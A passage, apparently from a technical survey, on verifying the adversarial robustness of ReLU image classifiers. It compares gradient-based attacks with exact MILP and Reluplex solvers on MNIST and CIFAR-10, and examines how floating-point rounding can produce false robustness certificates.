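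The saving applies only to the last layer of ReLUs. *SART* extends it by treating each layer in turn as the last one, which tightens the bounds for later layers. The complete verifier built on this method cut the timeout rate by up to 22% and the running time by up to 58.3% compared with MIPVerify, and by up to 53% and 74.5% compared with Marabou. These are the best cases across several benchmarks, so typical gains are smaller.

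Liao and colleagues exactly encode a few ReLUs that have a large effect on the result, using 0-or-1 variables, and use the triangle relaxation for the rest. To choose which ReLUs to encode exactly, they solve one linear program and estimate from its solution how much relaxing each ReLU distorts the result. For the same accuracy, this method needed about a sixth as many 0-or-1 variables as an earlier selection rule.

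Liao and colleagues tested verifiers on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 ReLUs at radius 0.026. Attacks had found adversarial inputs for 10% of the images, so at most 90% could be robust. With up to 10,000 seconds per image, a full MILP proved 40% robust and Marabou 2.0 proved 28%. They then combined their partial MILP with a short run of α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that had won the yearly verification competition four times in a row. Across six difficult networks, this combination left 8–15% of the images undecided, compared with 20–58% for α,β-CROWN alone with a limit of 2,000 seconds.

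In a bisection for ε*, a proof from a partial MILP raises δ_min just as one from a complete solver does, because the relaxation can't exclude a real adversarial input. If the partial MILP fails to prove that a ball contains no adversarial input, δ_max stays the same until an attack or a complete solver finds one. A search could therefore use the partial method for the smaller radii and the complete solver only for the last part of the interval.

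## How gradient-based attacks look for a small perturbation

A gradient-based attack starts at or near the original input, calculates which small change would most reduce the correct class's lead, makes that change and repeats. Each step normally takes a forward pass, which computes the scores for the current input, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers to compute the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Both passes use only the activation pattern at the current input, so the attack doesn't have to search through the possible patterns, but it also provides no information about regions it doesn't visit.

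*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) divides attacks into those that try to cause an error within a fixed distance and those that minimise the distance itself. The second kind either adds a penalty for keeping the right class or follows the boundary between classes.

### Fixed-budget attacks

The fast gradient method takes a single step. For an L∞ ball of radius δ it computes

x = clip(x₀ + δ·sign(∇L(x₀))).

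L is the loss, a number that rises as the network does worse on the correct class. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that class. ∇L is the gradient of the loss, sign turns each of its components into +1, −1 or 0, and clip moves any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. Every pixel with a nonzero slope therefore changes by the full δ, unless clipping stops it. If the loss were linear, no other point in the ball would have a higher loss. In a real network, ReLUs switch on or off during the step, so the direction calculated at x₀ can be wrong by the end of it.

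Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

x_{k+1} = clip_δ(x_k + η·sign(∇L(x_k))).

Here η is the step size, and clip_δ also keeps every pixel within δ of its original value. A refined version, APGD, halves the step size when progress stalls and returns to the best point so far.

Like a solver query at radius δ, these attacks look for an adversarial example within a fixed distance of the input, so bisecting over δ turns them into searches for a minimum. For L∞, Cinà and colleagues start at a radius of 1/255. They double it after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one of each, then bisect between those two radii. They allow ten runs and 2,000 forward and backward passes in total, or about 100 steps per run.

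### Penalty attacks

Carlini and Wagner put distance and misclassification into one quantity and minimise it:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖ + c·f(x), where f(x) = max(max_{i≠t} Z_i(x) − Z_t(x), 0).

Z_i is the score for class i, and t is the target class. The penalty f is the amount by which the target's score falls below the highest score among the other classes, and it is 0 once the target's score is at least as high. For L2, the attack uses the squared distance. It also writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and runs gradient descent on w. If the objective clipped the pixels instead, its gradient with respect to a pixel far outside the permitted range would be zero, so descent couldn't bring that pixel back.

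The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the distance. If c is too small, the input with the lowest total still has the right class. If c is too large, the early steps reduce f as fast as possible and ignore the distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found more distant inputs. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of penalties, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, for a total of 200,000 steps per image and target.

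The choice of penalty f also affects the size of the perturbation found. Of the seven penalties compared, the best gave distances about a third of those from the worst, cross-entropy, which was the usual choice in earlier work. Cross-entropy's average slope was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and ½ at the closest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search is hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. Later methods such as PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) adjust the balance between distance and penalty during a single run.

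The L0 distance counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner instead run their L2 attack repeatedly and, after each run, freeze the pixels that contribute least. They end with a set of pixels that the procedure can't reduce further, though a smaller set may exist.

### Attacks that follow the boundary

Let s(x) be the right class's lead over a wrong class, and let g be its gradient. If s were linear, the nearest point in L2 distance at which the lead disappears would be

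x − s(x)·g/‖g‖₂²,

at distance s(x)/‖g‖₂. For L∞, the distance is s(x)/‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the slopes. The earlier unit with 784 weights of size 0.5 has a sum of 392, so a lead of 3.92 disappears at a distance of 0.01.

DeepFool, an L2 attack, treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary, and recalculates until the class changes. It stops at the first adversarial input it reaches, even if another is closer to the original input.

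Three later attacks keep searching for a smaller perturbation after they find an adversarial example. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) takes only the perturbation's direction from the gradient and sets its length separately, with a radius r. It multiplies r by 1 − γ after a success and by 1 + γ after a failure, where γ is a small number such as 0.05. The perturbation moves back and forth across the boundary while its direction improves. FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends this idea to the other norms and shrinks the adjustments during the run. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) moves to the linearised boundary with a bias towards the original input, and after each success moves part of the way back to that input.

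Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) similarly modified APGD in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Their version takes its first radius from the linear estimate above and then adjusts the radius as FMN does, so one run replaces the ten runs of a bisection.

When any of these attacks succeeds, it returns a misclassified input whose distance from the original is an upper bound on ε*. If rounding the pixels to the 256 brightness levels restores the right class, Carlini and Wagner change one pixel at a time until the class is wrong again, and they report that this always worked. None of the attacks rules out a closer misclassified input.

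### Gradient descent on the example network

At the example network's original input, 0.1, the score falls as x rises, so descent moves right. With steps of 0.2 it goes through these points:

| x | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The class has changed at x = 1.1, and shrinking the perturbation brings the attack back to x = 1, a distance of 0.9 from the original input. To reach the true minimum perturbation, at x = −0.4, an attack would have to pass through a rise in the score from 0.9 to 1 and then a flat stretch between 0 and −0.2 before the score began to fall.

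The other attacks end at the same place. DeepFool's formula gives a step of 0.9 to the right, which lands on x = 1 at once. DDN's radius settles around 0.9, because any smaller perturbation to the right fails. A penalty attack minimises

(x − 0.1)² + c·max(s(x), 0),

and descent from 0.1 stops at x = 0.1 + c/2, which first reaches 1 when c = 1.8. The total there is 0.81. At x = −0.4 it is only 0.25, so an exact minimisation of the same formula would have found ε*. In fact −0.4 has the lowest total for every c above about 0.3. The penalty formula is sound, and the error comes from the descent.

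A different starting point can help:

| Starting point | Slope of the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 | −1 | x = 1, distance 0.9 |
| between −0.2 and 0 | 0 | no movement |
| below −0.2 | 5 | x = −0.4, distance 0.5 |

A penalty attack does move in the flat stretch, but the distance term pulls it back to the right. Carlini and Wagner choose random starting points from the ball whose radius is the smallest distance found so far. Here that ball runs from −0.8 to 1, and a third of it lies below −0.2. Five random restarts have a 13% chance of all missing that third, and ten have a less than 2% chance. No number of restarts within 0.3 of the original input would find it.

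These odds get much worse with more inputs. If a starting point had to fall in the right third of the range for each of ten pixels, about one restart in 59,000 would work. Carlini and colleagues found that taking random steps before the descent helped little on their small MNIST network, but a small step towards the minimum that Reluplex had found was enough for descent to reach it. In the worst cases, the gradient at the original image led away from the minimum for most target classes, as it does in the example.

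### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Suppose that bisection on the example network uses PGD from 0.1 in place of the solver, with x = 1 as the known adversarial input:

| Radius | PGD from 0.1 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | fails | UNSAT |
| 0.675 | fails | SAT |
| 0.7875 | fails | SAT |
| 0.84375 | fails | SAT |
| 0.871875 | fails | SAT |

If the search treats each failure as UNSAT, it ends with an interval from 0.871875 to 0.9, which doesn't contain ε*. The upper end is still a valid upper bound on ε*, but the lower end is only a radius at which this attack failed with these settings. The same attack may succeed at a smaller radius, because its steps can take a different path there.

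The attack's failure at 0.45 agrees with the correct answer, but its output looks the same as in the other four failures. A solver returns UNSAT only after it has ruled out every activation pattern in the ball. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ball contains no adversarial input is coNP-complete. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, some balls with no adversarial input therefore have no short proof that they contain none, so it would be surprising if a few thousand passes could provide such a proof.

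Besides local minima, attacks can fail because the gradient vanishes. Suppose the right class's score is 120 higher than every other score. Softmax then gives each other class a probability of about 10⁻⁵², which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores 0. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly 0, and PGD doesn't move. The scores may still have a clear slope, which is a good reason to attack them directly, as Carlini and Wagner do. A defence can make the gradient vanish without moving the nearest adversarial input. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their collection, which contains only gradient-based attacks, doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that hide or remove the gradient.

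Attacks can also fail because of how they are implemented. *AttackBench* includes versions of the same attacks from different libraries. For L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in the ART library. The ART version made five random starts at every radius where the original made one, so it used up its passes before it reached the smaller radii. For L∞ attacks on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the original version scored 39.1% and another library's version 97%. The original used cross-entropy there, while the better version used a loss based on differences between class scores. Testing with only the weaker version would have made the networks seem much more robust than they are.

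### The strongest attacks now, and what they cost

*AttackBench* compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, with at most 2,000 passes per image. Its score depends on the best distance that any tested attack found for each image. Take two images with best distances of 0.2 and 0.6, and an attack that finds 0.3 and 0.6. Plot the share of images that survive at each radius up to 0.6. The area under the curve is 0.4 for the best distances and 0.45 for this attack. The score is

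(0.6 − 0.45)/(0.6 − 0.4) = 75%.

These were the leaders on CIFAR-10:

| Norm | Best attack | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, a method designed for L0 | 98.4% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% |
| L2 | DDN, level with APGD | 92.9% |
| L∞ | APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn | 97.6% |

The same attacks led on ImageNet, except that APGD narrowly beat PDPGD for L1 but took about three times as long. Nearly all the leading attacks set the step length independently of the gradient's size, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) names the same four methods as the most reliable, though it draws on the earlier measurements.

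A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the collection did better. If every attack stopped at 0.9 on the example network, the benchmark would use 0.9 as the best possible distance. Marro and Lombardi's collection UG100 is an exception because it contains distances that a MILP solver has proved minimal, but only for small networks.

The 2026 benchmark by Scionis and colleagues combines attacks and keeps the closest result for each image. They chose the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. They compared these combinations with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that is the standard test for defences. At 12,000 passes, the combinations scored at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks for L1, 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞.

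These scores cover the whole range of radii, whereas AutoAttack works at one radius at a time. At the standard L∞ radii, AutoAttack was still stronger on 8 of the 13 networks, though by only 0.2 percentage points on average. It also needed fewer passes at those radii, between 192 and 6,691 per image depending on the network.

The largest L∞ combination uses 8,700 of its 12,000 passes for random restarts, so local minima are evidently a practical problem on large networks too. Tripling the number of passes from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average score from 99.3% to 99.6% for L∞ and from 97.8% to 98.9% for L1. These small gains could mean that the attacks are close to the true minimum, or that they all miss the same closer inputs.

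To save passes when comparing two defences, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting the new one if it already looks weaker at every radius after 4,000 passes than the old one did after 12,000, since more passes can only make it look worse. But this rule can reject the better defence, because the old defence's distances are also only upper bounds. For example, if an attack finds a distance of 0.9 on the old network and 0.7 on the new one, but the true minima are 0.5 and 0.7, the rule rejects the more robust network.

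An attack's running time is the number of passes times the time per pass, which grows roughly in line with the amount of arithmetic in the network. A forward pass through Carlini and colleagues' MNIST network takes about 20,000 multiplications and a backward pass about as many, so 1,000 steps take about 40 million, a trivial amount for a modern processor. Larger networks need a GPU, which can process many images at once. With nearly the same number of passes, σ-zero took 4.3 seconds on one of the CIFAR-10 networks in *AttackBench* and 292 seconds on another. When Cinà and colleagues ran the five best L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 one image at a time, each took between 9 and 12 seconds.

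Attacks on small networks take even less computing time. Marro and Lombardi ran six attacks and a random-noise test on about 2,300 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with nine networks for each collection. This took about eight hours on a desktop computer with one mid-range GPU, or less than a second per image and network. Their main experiment took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster, but that total includes slower attack settings and test runs as well as the MILP solver's search for the exact minima, so it doesn't show how much time the solver alone took.

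## How close the attacks come to the true minimum

Only an exact solver can show how far an attack's distance lies above the minimum distance, ε*. On networks small enough for a solver to finish, the better attacks found distances that averaged about 2% to 13% above ε*, but on some inputs the gap was much larger.

### Ninety searches on a small MNIST network

Carlini and colleagues compared two versions of their 72-ReLU MNIST network, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. The adversarial training followed Madry and colleagues (2017), whose method generates adversarial examples with PGD during training and trains the network to classify them correctly. Carlini and colleagues picked ten images arbitrarily and targeted all nine wrong classes for each, which makes 90 searches per network and norm. Each search was a bisection with Reluplex, starting from the result of the Carlini–Wagner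 attack.

| Network and norm | Searches | Attack's mean distance | Solver's mean distance | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| | all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 finished | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| | all 90 | 7.551 | 7.492 | 3.3% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| | all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |
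| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 finished | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |
| | all 90 | 8.187 | 8.128 | 4.5% |

The last column averages the improvements from the individual searches, so it differs from the improvement calculated from the two mean distances. If the solver's distance is 11.6% below the attack's, the attack's distance is about 13% above the minimum. Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion from the ordinary network's L1 searches, because only six finished.

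Subtracting the finished searches from the rows for all 90 gives the figures for those that timed out. On the ordinary network, the 52 unfinished L∞ searches started from an average distance of about 0.078, compared with 0.042 for the finished ones. The solver had improved on the attack by only about 2% when time ran out. So the solver mostly finished where an adversarial input was close. The 6.0% gap for all 90 searches is probably too low, since a timeout counts as almost no gap even if a much closer adversarial input exists.

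Some gaps were far larger than the average. In many searches, the minimum distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the gaps ranged from 21% to 47%, and at 47% the attack's distance is nearly twice the minimum.

Carlini and colleagues trace these gaps to the local minima described earlier. They also found that when the attack did badly for one target class, it often did badly for other targets of the same image. A plausible reason is that all nine attacks start from the same image, and so from the same activation pattern. Attacking all nine classes is therefore a weaker check than nine independent attempts.

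### A larger comparison with several attacks

Ninety searches from ten images are a small sample. Marro and Lombardi's comparison covers over 2,200 images and nine networks for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured untargeted L∞ distances and kept the closest adversarial example found by any attack in their pool. MIPVerify then searched for the exact minimum, starting with a ball whose radius was slightly larger than that example's distance. The first run had a limit of 120 seconds. If it didn't prove a minimum, a second run had up to 7,200 seconds.

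The networks had to be small for MIPVerify to prove minima. They have between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters and between 100 and 1,800 ReLUs, and five of the six architectures have only one hidden layer. Their accuracy is 84–96% on MNIST and 32–56% on CIFAR-10, well below what larger networks achieve. Even on these networks, MIPVerify failed to prove a minimum for 11.95% of the MNIST cases and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 cases. Marro and Lombardi excluded these cases, leaving about 35,000 proven minima.

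The table shows how far the mean distance found by each attack lay above the exact one, averaged over the nine networks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 508.7% |
| Fast gradient method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414.5% | 1,206.8% |

The Carlini–Wagner result for MNIST is of the same order as the 13% from the earlier study, so the pool's much smaller gap comes mainly from combining attacks. No single attack does well on both datasets. DeepFool is the best on CIFAR-10 but among the worst on MNIST.

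An attack with a poor average can still help the pool by succeeding on inputs where the others fail. The clearest case is the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified input and moves along the class boundary. Removing it raises the pool's gap on MNIST from 4.1% to 6.8%, a larger increase than removing any other attack causes. Its very poor result on CIFAR-10 probably comes from its settings, since its gap there fell to 50.6% with far fewer steps, each a hundred times larger.

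More computing time did not reliably bring the pool of attacks closer to the minimum. Marro and Lombardi also ran the pool with much faster settings, which gave a gap of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gap was slightly smaller than with the slow settings.

In absolute terms, the pool came within 1/255 of the true minimum, one brightness level of an image file, for 79.8% of the MNIST cases and 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 cases. Coming within one level means less on CIFAR-10 because the minima there must often be tiny. Even the fast gradient method, whose distances were 32% too large, came within one level for 69% of the CIFAR-10 cases.

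The pool's gap also varied between networks, from 0.3% on one CIFAR-10 network to 8.8% on one MNIST network, where fewer than half of the images were within one brightness level. The share of solved cases varied even more. For one CIFAR-10 network, MIPVerify proved the minimum for only 56% of the images. The gap for that network was measured only on those images and could be larger on the rest.

Marro and Lombardi's dataset UG100 contains the exact adversarial inputs and those the attacks found, so anyone can compare a new attack with the true minimum on the same images and networks without rerunning the solver. The APGD versions that lead the L∞ ranking in *AttackBench* would be worth testing this way, since neither study included them and they may come closer to the minimum.

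### Small gaps and wrong verdicts at a fixed radius

Many robustness tests check only whether a network withstands every change up to a given size, so a small error in distance can give the wrong result. If the true minimum is 0.098 and the attack finds 0.102, the attack is only 4% off, but a test at radius 0.1 would wrongly count the image as robust.

Tjeng and colleagues counted such errors by comparing PGD with MIPVerify on the whole MNIST test set. The table covers four networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, all trained to be robust at the radius used to test them. The percentages in the second to fourth columns are shares of the test set. Both error rates include images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation. The last column excludes these images and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images that PGD missed.

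| Radius | Wrong without any change | Error rate found by PGD | Exact error rate | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At radius 0.4, PGD failed to find an adversarial input for more than 40% of the correctly classified images that had one within that radius. MIPVerify found one for every image on which PGD succeeded.

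The misses were concentrated among images whose minimum was close to the test radius. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD starts at a random point in the ball and succeeds only if descent from there leads to an adversarial input. If ε* is well below the radius, descent from a large part of the ball usually leads to one, but if ε* is only just below it, that part can be small. In the example network, the starts that lead to x = −0.4 make up a third of the ball at radius 0.9 but only a fifth at radius 0.5.

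Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could look robust to PGD if its training left as many minima as possible just inside the test radius. A defence could do this even by accident. Their analysis of the adversarial inputs that PGD missed used a single random start per image, so restarts or a pool of attacks would find some of them. Comparing distances also shows how many images are near the limit, which a single pass-or-fail test does not.

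### Did adversarial training move the minimum?

If adversarial training only made the Carlini–Wagner attack less effective, the attack's distances would rise while the exact minima stayed where they were. Carlini and colleagues could test this on the 35 L∞ searches that finished on both networks:

| Network | Attack's mean distance | Mean minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.180 | 0.165 |

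The mean minimum perturbation rose by a factor of 4.2, so the training did move adversarial inputs further away on this network. The increase is 323%, not the 423% that Carlini and colleagues report, which is the ratio between the two means.

In 7 of the 35 searches, the minimum was smaller after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average. A defence that helps on average can therefore make a particular image easier to attack towards a particular target class. The averages also treat all target classes equally, whereas the untargeted ε* depends only on the nearest wrong class. If training moved eight classes further away and one closer, the average could rise while ε* fell.

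The factor of 4.2 may also be too high for the full set of 90 searches, because the 35 pairs include only searches that finished on the ordinary network, and those tended to have small minima on that network. The first table still shows that the mean minimum over all 90 rose by a factor of at least 2.8. On the ordinary network, the mean minimum is at most 0.061, because searches that timed out are counted at their upper bounds. On the adversarially trained network, 81 searches finished with a mean of 0.193, so even if the minimum in the other nine were 0, the mean over all 90 would be about 0.17.

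However, this result comes from only ten images and one pair of networks. Training starts from random weights, so another run of the same method produces a different network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports extreme variance in proven robustness between networks that differ in their random seed. A convincing test of a training method would need several networks of each kind.

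Carlini and colleagues also checked whether the adversarially trained network had overfit, learning to resist the attack used in training but not others, and found no evidence that it had. On the 35 shared searches, the solver improved on the attack by 12.3% for the ordinary network and 11.2% for the adversarially trained one. If the training had mainly obstructed gradient methods, the second figure should have been clearly larger.

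The larger study gives a different picture. Marro and Lombardi trained each architecture both ways, and the pool's gap was larger after adversarial training in all six:

| Architecture | Gap, ordinary | Gap, adversarially trained | Solved, ordinary | Solved, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1.5% | 2.5% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| MNIST B | 3.4% | 4.3% | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| MNIST C | 4.5% | 8.8% | 86.2% | 97.3% |
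| CIFAR-10 A | 1.6% | 4.4% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 1.4% | 3.2% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 100% | 100% |

Adversarial training therefore seems to make the minimum somewhat harder for attacks to find, as well as changing it. The effect is small, since judging the training by the pool's distances alone would overstate its benefit by only about 1% to 4%. The share of images solved differs between the two kinds of network, so the figures don't cover exactly the same images, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the direction is consistent.

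### Why adversarially trained networks were easier to verify

The last two columns of that table show that, for both norms, Reluplex finished far more searches on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, which confirms another finding from the earlier study. Carlini and colleagues had expected the opposite because the searches on the adversarially trained network started from larger distances.

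They tested one explanation, that the adversarially trained network relies less on the nonlinearity of its ReLUs. For each search, they counted the ReLUs that switched between active and inactive on the way from the original image to the adversarial one. The counts showed no statistically significant difference between the two networks.

That count may not capture what makes a query hard, though. A solver has to split on unstable ReLUs, whose state its bounds don't fix across the whole ball, and many of these may have the same state at the two points that Carlini and colleagues compared. Tjeng and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs instead, and found an average of only 55 out of 400 at radius 0.1 in an adversarially trained MNIST network. They suggest that a network that must give the same answer throughout a ball ends up with more ReLUs that never change state there.

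This is the most plausible explanation so far, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Tjeng and colleagues plotted the number of stable ReLUs only for robustly trained networks, not for an ordinary one. Training for the 400-ReLU network also penalised large weights in the first layer. This pushes many of them towards zero, which can speed up verification by itself. On another network, setting 90% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights to zero cut the mean time from 312 to 22 seconds.

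Stable ReLUs can't be the only thing that affects how many cases are solved. Marro and Lombardi's third training method adds a term to adversarial training that rewards stable ReLUs, and it also removes small weights. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the share of solved cases from 81% to 93% and from 56% to 82% on two of the CIFAR-10 architectures, but lowered it from 95% to 82% on the largest MNIST architecture.

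### Evidence from larger networks

On networks too large for exact solvers, no one can measure how much larger an attack's perturbation is than the true minimum, but finding a closer adversarial input proves that the attack missed the minimum. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) introduced an attack that picks linear regions one after another and finds the closest adversarial input within each, without following the gradient. In 17 of 18 experiments, it found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack, by up to 9%.

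That version could handle only fully connected networks with up to about 10,000 units. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended it to networks with more than 2.5 million units. The extended attack samples random points near the best adversarial input so far, solves the problem in the regions that contain those points, and moves to any closer input it finds. It checks 400 or 500 regions in all.

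They report that PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack overestimate L2 robustness on some networks, sometimes by a large margin, especially on networks trained adversarially against L∞ changes and networks trained for provable robustness. This is consistent with the larger gaps that Marro and Lombardi measured after adversarial training, although they measured L∞ distances.

The region search is not guaranteed to reach the minimum either. It relies on closer adversarial inputs being near the ones it has already found. In the example network, sampling in a small ball around x = 1 would never reach the region below −0.2. The improvements by Croce and colleagues therefore give only a lower bound on how far the other attacks were from the minimum.

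### What an average gap means for one input

An attack's distance alone may not show whether a network meets a safety requirement. Suppose the requirement is that no change of up to 0.1 may alter the network's answer for a particular input, and the best attack finds an adversarial input at 0.12. If that distance is 4.1% too large, the average for the pool on MNIST, the minimum is about 0.115 and the network meets the requirement. If the minimum is 47% lower than the attack's distance, as in the worst case for the digit 9, it is about 0.064 and the network fails.

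This uncertainty matters less for comparing networks over thousands of images. Marro and Lombardi found that a straight line through the pool's distances predicted the exact minima very well, with an average R² of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10, where 1 is a perfect prediction. An attack that always overestimated the minimum by 10% would be as useful as an exact solver for many purposes, because one could correct for the error.

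They also used this regularity to estimate a cautious lower limit for single inputs. For each network, they fitted a line that only 1% of the exact minima should fall below, then tested it on images not used in the fit. With the slow settings, between 0.9% and 1.2% of the minima fell below the line. With the fast settings, the figure for one CIFAR-10 network averaged 4.1%. A system could use this limit to check each input as it arrives, by running an attack and passing the input to a person or a slower model if the corrected distance is too small.

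Such a limit is a statistical estimate that is wrong for about one input in a hundred, with no way to tell which one. Fitting it requires exact minima for many images on the same network, so it isn't available for networks too large for a solver. The fit also uses only images whose minimum the solver could prove. The limit applies only to new inputs that resemble those images, and an attacker can look for exceptions.

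A single query at radius 0.1 is enough to check the requirement in the example without finding the exact minimum, provided that a solver can finish the query.

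## Whether the guarantee survives rounding and software errors

An UNSAT answer applies to the network as encoded in the formula, which computes with real numbers. The solver and the deployed network usually compute in floating point, which rounds the result of each operation to about seven significant decimal digits in 32-bit arithmetic and about sixteen in 64-bit. The guarantee can therefore fail because rounding errors led the solver to a wrong answer, or because the deployed network makes rounding errors that the formula leaves out.

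Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs that add the same terms in different orders can therefore compute different scores from the same weights.

### Rounding inside the solver

Katz and colleagues did not use exact fractions in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic, and a large network can require millions of pivots. Each pivot rewrites the equations using coefficients that earlier pivots have already rounded, so the errors accumulate. Reluplex avoids pivots that divide by extremely small numbers, as is standard, and also checks how much error has accumulated.

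After every 5,000 pivots, Reluplex puts the current values of the variables into the original equations and adds up the mismatches. For example, if the current values are a₁ = 0.3000004, x = 0.3 and r₁ = 0, the equation r₁ = a₁ − x from the example network contributes 0.0000004. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, Reluplex rebuilds its current equations from the original ones. Rebuilding usually takes far fewer pivots than the search had made, so less error builds up. Most of the aircraft experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer.

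Katz and colleagues state that this procedure "does not guarantee soundness". The check measures errors in the current values, but an UNSAT answer also depends on the bounds the solver has derived. If rounding lowers an upper bound from 0.5000001 to 0.5, the solver may discard a real adversarial input, and rebuilding the equations doesn't correct the bound.

### Certified networks that still fail

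Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found adversarial inputs inside balls that MIPVerify had certified as free of them. They attacked two small convolutional networks trained to be robust, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. The method darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. It then used the verifier to find the input in the ball where the correct class had the smallest lead, and tried tiny random changes to that input until rounding error changed the predicted class.

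They tested 32 images from each collection on five convolution implementations available in PyTorch. The table shows how many images they succeeded on.

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

That makes 82 successes in 320 attempts. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of them. In 18 cases the network misclassified the verifier's own input, with no random changes. Many attempts failed because MIPVerify timed out before locating the boundary precisely, so 82 is probably an underestimate. But Jia and Rinard chose the brightness of each image to make the certificate fragile. Their result shows what someone who controls the input can do, but it is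 little evidence of how often an ordinary image has a false certificate.

MIPVerify uses floating point, so these failures could come from the verifier, the network or both. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) attacked a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Any false certificate must therefore come from rounding in the network. The certifier bounds how fast the scores can change with L2 distance, and certifies an image if the correct class's lead is too large to disappear within the radius.

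Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers he tried, but only at tiny radii. These ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit arithmetic, and from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ with 16-bit arithmetic. At the radii normally used to test these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, a PGD search among 8-bit images found no false certificate.

Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. Near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most of the small differences that distinguish the classes. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an adversarial image within the normal radius. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10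 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. The search can miss adversarial images, so the true numbers may be higher.

Rounding is therefore a minor concern for a normally trained network at a typical perturbation radius, but a serious one if the network comes from an untrusted supplier. Murray also describes work by Szász and colleagues on networks with hidden faults that appear only when sums are computed in a particular order or at a particular precision. Tests on one machine may therefore miss faults that appear on another.

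### Why the minimum is the worst place

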